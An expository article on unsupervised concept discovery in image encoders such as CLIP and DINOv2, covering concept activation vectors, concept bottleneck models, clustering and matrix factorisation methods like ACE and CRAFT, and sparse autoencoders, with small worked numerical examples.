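# Unsupervised concept discovery in image models and the alignment of discovered concepts for downstream use

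## What a concept is in an image model, and how labelled concepts are extracted

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of methods for finding recurring patterns inside an image model without labelled examples or a predefined list of concepts. An image model turns a picture into vectors of numbers, which it uses to classify the picture or retrieve similar ones. Some patterns in these numbers appear whenever a picture contains stripes, a beak, or a metal ball. Someone must then establish which patterns correspond to which human concepts, and correct those that correspond to none, before a classifier or a reasoning program relies on them. This step is called concept alignment, and it is distinct from the alignment of AI systems with human values.

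In supervised extraction, researchers choose a concept, label pictures that have it, and look for it in the model. This method is easier to understand than unsupervised discovery, and it supplies several of the tests for discovered concepts.

### Activations, CLIP and DINOv2

An activation is the vector that a chosen layer of the model produces for an image or part of one. Many current image encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and compute one vector per patch. Researchers can keep these patch vectors or use a single vector for the whole image. The single vector comes either from the class token, an extra vector that the transformer computes alongside the patches, or from the mean of the patch vectors (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). This choice limits what can be found later, because on a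 16 by 16 grid, an object that fills one patch contributes only 1/256 of the mean. Each patch vector also links what it encodes to a location in the image.

Two encoders appear often in this work. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first, CLIP, on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to vectors. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. This puts images and text in a shared space, where we can compare a photograph with the words "striped wing" by measuring the angle between their vectors.

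DINOv2 learns from images alone. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) gathered 142 million images and trained a student network to match the output of a teacher network, which is a running average of the student's earlier versions. The student and teacher see different crops of the same picture, and the student must match the teacher even for some patches that are blanked out in its own crop. The researchers object to training on captions because captions only approximate what is in a picture, so fine detail may never reach the vectors. However, DINOv2 has no text encoder to connect its vectors to words, so names for its concepts have to come from elsewhere.

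### Image, object and attribute

A concept is a property or kind of thing that several images share. It can describe a whole image ("a beach", "there is a dog somewhere"), one object in it ("sphere"), or an attribute of one object ("red", "made of metal"). The level matters when an image contains more than one object. For example, an image of a red cube beside a blue sphere has the same image-level concepts (red, blue, cube and sphere) as an image of a blue cube beside a red sphere. A program needs an encoding that links each colour to its object to tell the two images apart. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) is one attempt to learn such object-level concepts without labels, in a form that people can inspect and revise.

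### Concepts as directions

Nearly all the methods rest on one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j .$$

Here h(x) is the activation for image x, each w_j is a fixed vector that represents one concept, and ρ_j(x) is the amount of that concept in the image. The vectors w_j, called concept directions, together form a dictionary, and the list of amounts for one image is its code. If the hypothesis holds, "striped" adds the same vector to an activation whether the picture shows a shirt or a zebra.

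This remains a working assumption for vision models. Discovery methods usually look for a dictionary that has more directions than the activation has dimensions, keeps those directions nearly perpendicular to one another, and uses only a few of them for each image. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a dictionary can meet all three conditions and still contain nothing a person would recognise, because none of the conditions refers to human meaning. They also point to work on concepts that interact or need several dimensions. A single direction is a poor fit for hue, for example, because hue is circular.

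Concepts have to be searched for because they often don't correspond to single neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, such neurons become more common in later layers, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them almost perpendicular directions (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024).

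Shi and colleagues give a small example of how a space can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a picture contains one concept in the amount 1, a reading along that concept's direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −1/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three amounts exactly. If the picture contains all three concepts in equal amounts, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for a picture with none of them. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions is therefore useful only where few of them occur together.

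Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts on perpendicular directions and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but the two directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost, because only the coordinate system has changed. Whether single neurons are unreliable is disputed as of 2026. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that in larger CLIP-type and DINOv2 models, one population of neurons becomes more selective while the rest does not.

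### Extracting a labelled concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard method for extracting a labelled concept. A researcher collects pictures that have the concept, such as "striped", and random pictures as negatives. In some of the paper's experiments, 30 concept pictures from a search engine were enough. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. A linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept is called a linear probe. Its boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept pictures.

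Take an invented layer with two neurons, in which stripes add (1, 1) to the activation and redness adds (1, −1).

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| striped, not red | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red, not striped | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| striped and red | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 has the value 1 both for a picture that is only striped and for one that is only red, so no threshold on it separates striped pictures from the rest. Neuron 2 cannot separate them either, because it has the value 0 both for a picture with neither property and for a picture with both. The sum of the two neurons is 2 for every striped picture and 0 for every other picture. A linear classifier finds the boundary where the sum equals 1, and the CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). The same procedure for "red" gives (0.71, −0.71).

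The remaining step is to test whether the model's prediction changes along the CAV. Write $h_k$ for the model's score for class k as a function of the activation a, and $v_C$ for the CAV. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v_C ,$$

the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves a little way towards the concept. Suppose that the score for "zebra" in the invented layer is the first neuron plus three times the second. The gradient is (1, 3). Along "striped" the derivative is (1 + 3) × 0.71, about 2.8, and along "red" it is (1 − 3) × 0.71, about −1.4. Stripes push the picture towards "zebra" and redness pushes it away. In a deep network the gradient differs from picture to picture, so Kim and colleagues report the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. They call this share the TCAV score.

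The recipe's weak point is that it returns a CAV for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random negatives, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors but gives little protection against a badly chosen set of examples. Suppose, in the invented layer, that all the striped pictures happen to be red and that the negatives are neither striped nor red. The positives sit at (2, 0) and the negatives at (0, 0), and the classifier separates them perfectly along (1, 0), halfway between "striped" and "red". The resulting CAV would score a plain red picture as high as a striped one that is not red, and it could pass the significance test every time. In a similar case from the paper, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to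 a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes.

With well-controlled examples, TCAV scores do reflect what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a printed caption, so that some relied on the caption and others on the object, and the scores tracked the difference. They also asked 50 people to identify which kind of network they were looking at. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) report in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that 52% were right when using saliency maps, which mark the influential pixels, while people shown TCAV scores were almost always right.

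Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from its presence in an activation up to a full account of the computation, and put a successful probe near the bottom. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read from the activation, but showing that the network uses the concept requires changing it and measuring the effect on behaviour. The directional derivative provides part of this evidence, for very small changes. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. If two concepts share a single dimension in opposite directions, no linear probe explains more than half the variance of either, yet a simple nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly as long as both are rare.

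### Concept bottleneck models and the price of labels

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build the concepts into the model in advance. One network, g, maps an image to k concept scores. A second, f, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). For bird photographs, g produces 112 scores for attributes such as wing colour, and f is a single linear layer that uses them to predict one of 200 species. There are three ways to train the pair. Independent training fits g to predict the concept labels from images and, separately, fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to predict the class from g's outputs. Joint training minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

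Since f receives nothing but the scores, a person can overwrite one and see the prediction change. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the x-rays the bottleneck cost no accuracy. On the birds it did: an ordinary network got 17.5% of test pictures wrong, a jointly trained bottleneck 19.9% and an independently trained one 24.0%. Joint training also has a failure of its own. When λ was too small on the x-rays, the scores drifted from their labels, and replacing them with the true values made the grade slightly worse. (A related fault is leakage, where a score carries information beyond its stated meaning that helps the classifier.)

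Koh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the ordinary bird network. The probes got 9% of the attribute labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck. The comparison favours the bottleneck, because training adjusted its whole network to the concept labels, whereas a probe can only take a weighted sum of what an ordinary network computes. Still, the result suggests that the concepts people care about may not be readily available in a model that was never trained to predict them.

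All this requires concept labels for the training images. For the bird set, 11,788 photographs times 112 attributes makes about 1.3 million yes-or-no labels, and the ones provided were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, so a model can score well on "black wings" by recognising crows. A CAV needs only a few dozen pictures, but somebody must still think of the concept first. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that concepts listed in advance may not predict the class well, or that the available images may not suffice to learn them.

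### What discovery offers instead

Concept discovery requires neither annotations nor a fixed vocabulary, and it can find distinctions the model makes that nobody thought to list. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that bottleneck models and discovery methods both learn a set of directions in activation space, but differ in how they choose it. Discovered directions have no names, however, and Rocchi and colleagues stress that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) also note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that the directions are not guaranteed to match what people find meaningful.

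So the steps, in order, are to discover the directions, inspect the pictures that score highest on each, match the directions to human concepts, name them, correct the bad ones, and only then use them. Skipping ahead is tempting because a plausible name is easy to get. De Santis and colleagues use a language model that accepts images to name each discovered concept, but they treat the name as a hypothesis. The same model then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures per concept, and they train their bottleneck on those marks instead of on the discovered scores.

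To check any of these steps one needs pictures whose concepts somebody already knows. Three datasets serve for most of this:

- CUB is the bird collection that Koh and colleagues used, with 200 species and attributes such as beak shape and wing colour.
- COCO has about 100,000 training photographs of everyday scenes, with objects labelled by crowd workers.
- CLEVR, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, designed as a test of visual reasoning, has 100,000 computer-generated scenes with the size, shape, material, colour and position of every object on record, though *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) cautions that it lacks the varied lighting and objects of real photographs.

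## Finding concepts by clustering and matrix factorisation

Clustering sorts activations into groups and treats each group as one concept. Matrix factorisation looks for a few directions whose weighted sums reconstruct every activation. Both methods need a table with one activation per row, and the concepts they find depend a good deal on how researchers build that table.

### Choices before the method runs

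The choice of layer limits the kinds of concept that can be found. In Inception-V3, an image classifier, earlier layers are better at grouping similar textures and colours, and later ones at grouping objects. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, chose a late layer as a compromise. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, argue for the last layer because only an average and a weighted sum separate it from the class scores, which lets them calculate a concept's effect on a score exactly. But by that layer, a classifier has to represent images of the same class similarly. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, point out that distinct concepts blend in the process, which can leave uninterpretable clusters.

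A row of the table can represent a whole image, a patch, a segment or a crop. Whole images are simplest, but their vectors retain little information about small objects. Patch vectors retain that information, but the patch grid cuts across objects. A segment follows visible edges, so it is more likely to show one thing. However, the model's input must be a full rectangle, so the space around the segment has to be filled. A rectangular crop needs no filling, but it includes anything else inside the rectangle.

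Some methods, including ACE and ICE (described below), run on images of one class at a time, while others use all classes together, according to *FICNN* (2023). Working within a class keeps the dictionary small and shows how the model recognises, say, police vans. However, the "wheel" directions found for police vans and for buses are separate vectors, which must be merged before a program can use a single "wheel" concept. A run on all classes gives a common dictionary, but its limited size may leave out concepts confined to one class. Fel, Picard and colleagues select images by the class the model predicts, rather than by their label, so that the table also includes the model's mistakes.

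The number of concepts is often a guess. Ghorbani and colleagues start from 25 clusters per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool, runs the same method with 10 by default. Choosing too few merges concepts, and choosing too many splits them. In one class, Ghorbani and colleagues got wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts, and they leave open whether the network represents them differently or whether they should be one. Zhang and colleagues suggest a less arbitrary method. They set a target for how well the reconstructed activations reproduce the model's predictions, then choose the number of concepts that meets it.

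### Activations as codes times a dictionary

Write A for the table, with n rows (one per image or piece of an image) and d columns (one per neuron). All these methods approximate it by a product,

$$A \approx ZD .$$

Each of the c rows of the dictionary D is a concept direction, and each of the n rows of Z is the code of one activation. The methods look for the Z and D that minimise $\lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and ZD. Rocchi and colleagues show that the methods differ only in the constraints they put on Z and D, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) had pointed out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*.

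| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | each row of Z is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | an activation belongs to one concept only |
| Singular-value decomposition | rows of D are perpendicular and have length 1 | amounts can be negative |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | no negative numbers in Z or D | concepts can only add to one another |
| Archetypal analysis | each row of D is a weighted average of real activations | directions stay close to the data |

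Sparse autoencoders fit the same form, with a small network computing Z and a cap on the number of non-zero entries in each row. Rocchi and colleagues list ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, under the perpendicular constraint. Zhang and colleagues tested that version but recommend non-negative factors.

A small invented table shows how much the constraint matters. Four patches have activations of three numbers each:

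$$
\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\2&0&1\\0&3&0\\4&3&2\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&3\\2&3\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

We can call the direction (2, 0, 1) "grass" and (0, 1, 0) "fence". The first patch shows a lot of grass, the second a little, the third only a fence, and the fourth a fence in grass.

K-means places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each row to its nearest centre. With two clusters, the best grouping puts the first, second and fourth patches together and leaves the third alone. The centre of the larger group is about (3.3, 1, 1.7). The fourth patch's code no longer records the fence, and the "grass" centre now includes some fence. A third cluster would hold the fourth patch alone, making "fence in grass" a separate concept beside "grass" and "fence". Ten concepts that can occur in any combination would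 need up to 1,023 clusters.

Non-negative factorisation recovers grass and fence exactly, up to the length of each direction, and gives the fourth patch the code (2, 3). Singular-value decomposition also rebuilds the table exactly, but uses different directions. The first, about (0.83, 0.38, 0.41), accounts for more of the table than any other single direction, and it mixes grass and fence. The second is about (−0.34, 0.92, −0.17), and a patch of pure grass gets a negative amount of it. Grass and fence are perpendicular in this example, so the requirement that directions be perpendicular did not rule them out.

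The non-negative version's success depends on the third patch, the only one that shows a fence without grass. If we delete that patch, the directions (2, 0, 1) and (4, 3, 2) rebuild the table just as exactly as before, but the second direction means "fence in grass".

Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured such trade-offs on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which is singular-value decomposition after subtracting the average row. On the last layer of ResNet50, a common classifier, they found:

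| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the codes | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Instability is how far the directions shift when the researchers repeat the run on different subsets of the data. PCA rebuilds activations best, but its instability of 0.38 makes its directions a poor basis for an explanation. PCA may also miss features that appear in every image of a class, such as the dog's head in dog pictures, because they add little variation. Non-negative factorisation is only slightly less accurate, and its codes are much easier to read. None of the three columns measures whether a person would recognise the concepts.

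### ACE: clustering image segments

Ghorbani and colleagues call their method Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). For one class it works as follows.

1. Take 50 images and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. The coarse cut is meant to catch objects and the fine one textures. This makes 7,250 segments.
2. Enlarge each segment to the model's input size, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the activation.
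3. Run K-means with 25 clusters and keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
4. Drop clusters that come from too few images. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images. It also stays if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept pictures.

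The last step applies the supervised test of Kim and colleagues, using clusters instead of hand-picked examples. This requires fitting many linear classifiers. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster calculation that gave similar results when used in ACE.

For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. In 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the classifier still gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, so for those classes, at least, the pieces were enough without their usual arrangement.

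Zhang and colleagues object that ACE provides no way to measure how much information it loses by discarding some segments and ignoring how far the rest lie from their cluster centres. It also provides no way to map the clusters back to a prediction.

### ICE and CRAFT: non-negative factors

Invertible concept-based explanation (ICE) uses the positions in the model's own grid instead of image segments. A convolutional network, the type of classifier in most of these experiments, computes one vector for each position in an image. Zhang and colleagues stack the vectors from all positions in all images of a class and factorise the stack into Z and D. Multiplying Z by D gives approximate activations, which they feed into the rest of the model to check whether the prediction stays the same. With 30 or more concepts, PCA and non-negative factorisation reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%, and K-means did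 worst of the three. The test was lenient because only each image's top five classes counted as candidates.

Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a position in the image, so that grass at the bottom of a picture is a different concept from grass at the top. This is hard to reconcile with the method as Zhang and colleagues describe it, since all positions share one dictionary. ICE would assign the two kinds of grass to different concepts only if the network's activations for them differed.

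CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization) works on image crops. Fel, Picard and colleagues cut random rectangles from the images and resize them to the model's input size. They argue that this does little harm because recent models see many crops in training. They record one averaged activation per crop and factorise the resulting table by updating Z and D in turn, since finding the best non-negative values for either factor is easy when the other is fixed. For a new image, they keep D fixed and solve only for the image's code.

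If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT's recursive step takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the parts have not yet merged. CRAFT also computes how the strength of a concept changes with each pixel. The strength is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula to differentiate, so CRAFT differentiates the conditions that the solution satisfies. An ordinary heat-map method then uses the resulting gradients to show where in the image the concept is.

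In one CRAFT example, ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A standard heat map shows where the evidence for this label is, but not what it is. CRAFT traces the label to the concepts "dirt", which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and "ski pants", which people typically wear when they shovel snow.

CRAFT has two practical limits. Alternating between the factors finds a good solution, but not necessarily the best or only one. Fel, Picard and colleagues saw little variation between runs, but this isn't guaranteed. CRAFT also needs non-negative activations. Many convolutional networks supply these because they set negative values to zero, but the patch vectors of a vision transformer usually contain both signs, so CRAFT cannot be applied to CLIP or DINOv2 without changes.

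### Singular-value decomposition

Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) allowed negative amounts in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*. They took every hundredth ImageNet training image, across all classes, and averaged each image's activation over positions. Singular value decomposition writes the table as $A = V \Sigma U^\top$, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the sizes of the directions, from largest to smallest. In the common form, D is $U^\top$ and Z is VΣ.

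The largest directions do not necessarily matter to the classifier, so Graziani and colleagues rank the directions again for each class. For each direction, they multiply its amount in an image by the rate at which the class score changes along it, then average over the images. Because the method does not guarantee that a person can understand the top-ranked directions, they then look at images with high amounts of each.

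The same directions help to find odd images. The method flagged 22% of 1,000 validation images as having unusual amounts of these directions. The classifier got 73% of the flagged images right, compared with 78% of the others. This difference is modest, but the method needs no labelling. The flagged training images included drawings, very blurred photographs, and a picture of both a shovel and a lawn mower, for which either label would be correct.

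### Importance and completeness

A discovered concept may be easy to recognise and still have no influence on the prediction. Researchers estimate that influence by calculating how much each concept contributes to a class score. For example, if the score is the first neuron minus the second plus the third, the patch of fence in grass, with code (2, 3), scores 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. Each unit of grass adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the score and each unit of fence subtracts 1. The patch's two units of grass therefore contribute 6 and its three units of fence contribute −3, which sum to 3.

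ICE allows this calculation to be done exactly in the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum. In earlier layers the rates differ from image to image. The TCAV score records only how often the rate is positive, not its size, so here it is 1 for grass and 0 for fence. Fel, Picard and colleagues add that such rates become noisier the further a layer is from the output.

They use total Sobol indices instead. They multiply the amount of each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activation, and watch how the output Y varies. The index of concept i is

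$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} ,$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. It is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can still change, as a share of the total. In the example the output is 6 times one random number minus 3 times another. The variances stand at 36 to 9, so grass gets 0.8 and fence 0.2. The index captures interactions between concepts, which a rate at one point misses, but it drops the sign: 0.2 does not reveal that the fence lowers the score.

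To compare the two measures, Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts from the reconstructed activations in order of importance. The class score fell faster when concepts were removed in the Sobol order than in the TCAV order. Ghorbani and colleagues instead removed the pixels that belong to a concept, and removing the top five concepts made more than 80% of the previously correct predictions wrong. Removing pixels is closer to what people mean by removing something from a picture, but the hole it leaves may itself affect the model.

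Completeness is the extent to which a set of concepts suffices to explain the model's predictions. One definition measures how well the prediction can be recovered from the concept scores alone. Another comes from multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), in which a concept can span several dimensions. MCD splits each activation into a part for each concept and a remainder perpendicular to them all. In the example, the activation (1, 0, 0) has a grass part (0.8, 0, 0.4) and a remainder (0.2, 0, −0.4). These parts contribute 1.2 and −0.2 to a score of 1. The contributions always add up to the score because the remainder contains whatever the concepts miss, so completeness is judged by the size of the remainder.

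### Filled backgrounds and fragments

ACE's segments have several problems. The network may respond to the colour of the grey fill around a segment or to the fill's outline. Enlarging a segment changes its scale and sometimes its proportions, so a small tyre may appear huge in the network's input. Segmenting by pixel similarity also often produces meaningless fragments or segments that contain several things at once.

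Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) try to remove these faults with HU-MCD, the method introduced in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. They use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects, to cut up 400 images per class, and they keep the pieces that cover at least 1% of the image. Each piece stays at its original position and size. A mask passes through the network being explained along with the image and blocks activations that come only from outside the piece. The first layer is exempt because very tight masks would otherwise lose the piece's shape. As a result, a narrow band of background still gets through.

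The method then clusters activations that lie close to a common flat subspace, such as a plane, and keeps the main directions within each cluster as one concept. The number of clusters is set by the average number of pieces per image. One of the concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, which suggests that the training pictures often show somebody holding the frog.

In a test, 41 people each saw a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, where guessing would give 20%. HU-MCD also did better than ACE when the researchers deleted or restored concepts in order of importance. The comparison covers only ten classes, and the importance scores require a layer followed only by linear steps. The method may also not be fully unsupervised, because SAM learned from outlines that people drew. Grobrügge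 and colleagues give this as a reason why SAM's pieces are easy to tell apart, so part of the gain may come from human judgement about where objects begin and end.

### Concepts as curved regions

Hue is circular, so neither a single direction nor a cluster centre can represent it. If patches of all hues lie on a ring in activation space, their average falls in the empty middle. Supervised extraction can work around this. For example, *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes two extensions of CAVs to concepts without a flat boundary.

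*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a manifold, which here means a region that may curve in any way. The method first uses UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbours together, to compress each activation of a vision transformer from 768 numbers to at most 50. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then finds dense regions of points and sets scattered points aside as noise. It determines the number of concepts from the data. Each patch gets a score between 0 and 1 for its membership in each region.

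To compare curved regions with other definitions of a concept, they assumed that a layer's concepts should agree best with those of a neighbouring layer, and counted how often this held in four vision transformers. For the class token, it held in 75 to 100% of layers with curved regions, depending on the model, and in 50 to 91% with K-means. For patch vectors, the advantage of curved regions was small. K-means matched them on two of the four models, and PCA did better on one. The test measures agreement between layers, so it gives no direct evidence that people would recognise the regions.

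Curved regions are also harder to use once found. Membership scores do not add up to an activation, so the removal tests used for directions have no simple counterpart. The clustering classed a rather high share of points as noise, perhaps because it is too slow to run on a denser sample. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a region may represent a colour but look like a dog concept if the only patches of that colour in the data show dogs.

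## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds activations from codes and a dictionary, but its dictionary is usually large. It computes each code in one pass through a trained layer, whereas non-negative factorisation solves an optimisation problem for each activation. Researchers can therefore train SAEs in small batches on far more data. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on more than 250 million patch vectors from DINOv2. With codes of similar sparsity, their best SAEs captured 90% of the variance in the activations, against 67% and 55% for two variants of non-negative factorisation. In an SAE, only the codes have to be non-negative, so SAEs, unlike CRAFT, also work on CLIP and DINOv2.

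### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation a with d numbers, an SAE with m units computes a code z and a reconstruction â:

$$z = \sigma\big((a-b)W + c\big), \qquad \hat a = zD + b .$$

The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder. W holds the encoder's weights, D is the dictionary, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

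$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) ,$$

where S is a penalty on codes with too many or too large entries, and λ sets its weight. The ratio m/d is the expansion factor. On DINOv2 activations of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 16 gives 12,288 units.

The main types of SAE differ in σ and S, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) set out in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. The simplest type sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, and uses the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the amounts in the code. Counting the non-zero amounts would measure sparsity more directly, but a count changes in jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. The L1 penalty has a gradient, but it makes every amount too small. If an activation contains 3 of a single direction and λ is 1, the loss for an amount z is (3 − z)² + z, which is lowest at 2.5 rather than 3. The SAE could also lower the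 penalty without making the code sparser, by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. This sets the sparsity exactly, but a picture of clear sky gets as many concepts as one of a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so some activations use more units than others. After training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold so that a picture's code doesn't depend on the other pictures in its batch. The threshold is the smallest positive value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. In their tests, which were on language models rather than image models, BatchTopK used a single unit for some activations and more than 80 for others, and it rebuilt activations better than TopK did.

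JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each unit and leave values above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the non-zero values, and training uses an approximate gradient because this count has no useful gradient of its own. The penalty weight λ controls the number of active units only indirectly, so reaching a chosen number takes several training runs.

We can compare the rules using three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an encoder that uses the same vectors without offsets. The activation (3, 1) gives the values 3, 1 and 2.6. A weaker activation, (0.5, 0.1), gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.38.

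| Rule | Code of (3, 1) | Code of (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3, 1, 2.6) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.38) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3, 0, 2.6) | (0.5, 0, 0.38) |
| BatchTopK, k = 2, both in one batch | (3, 1, 2.6) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 2 | (3, 0, 2.6) | (0, 0, 0) |

### The gap between one encoder pass and the best code

The TopK code of (3, 1) in this table rebuilds the activation badly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08). The two directions overlap, so the values count part of the activation twice. With the same directions, values of 2.25 and 1.25 would rebuild (3, 1) exactly.

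A trained encoder can use different vectors from the dictionary, and training would reduce this error. Training cannot remove the error in general, because the right amount of one direction depends on which others are active, and the encoder computes each value separately, before the active units are selected. In this example, the right amount of the first direction is 2.25 when the third direction is also active, but 3 when the second is.

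In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between an SAE's codes and the best codes its dictionary allows, using artificial activations whose true directions and codes they knew. They kept the trained dictionary fixed and searched for the best code for each activation. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 units, the search raised the correlation between recovered and true codes from 0.83 to 0.98, and the share of variance captured from 66% to 89%. It did not help when the dictionary was wrong. The dictionary of a TopK SAE with 12,288 units matched hardly any of the true directions, and the correlation stayed at 0.02.

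### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE trains several dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls. Its reconstruction error is a sum,

$$\sum_{m_i \in M} \lVert a - \hat a^{(m_i)} \rVert^2 ,$$

where the reconstruction $\hat a^{(m_i)}$ uses only the first $m_i$ units. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the sizes in M are either fixed beforehand or drawn at random for each batch. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild every activation without help from later units, so it does best with broad concepts such as "animal". Later units can add "dog" or "spaniel".

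Nesting changes only the reconstruction term, so researchers can combine it with ReLU or BatchTopK. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), nesting also reduces feature absorption, where a specific unit takes over cases that belong to a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same units return in another training run.

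### Choosing the size and sparsity

Pach and colleagues (2025) tested these choices on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They scored each unit's monosemanticity as the average DINOv2 similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the unit. To check the score, they showed people the top 16 pictures for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 79% of cases overall and in 94% of cases where the two scores were furthest apart.

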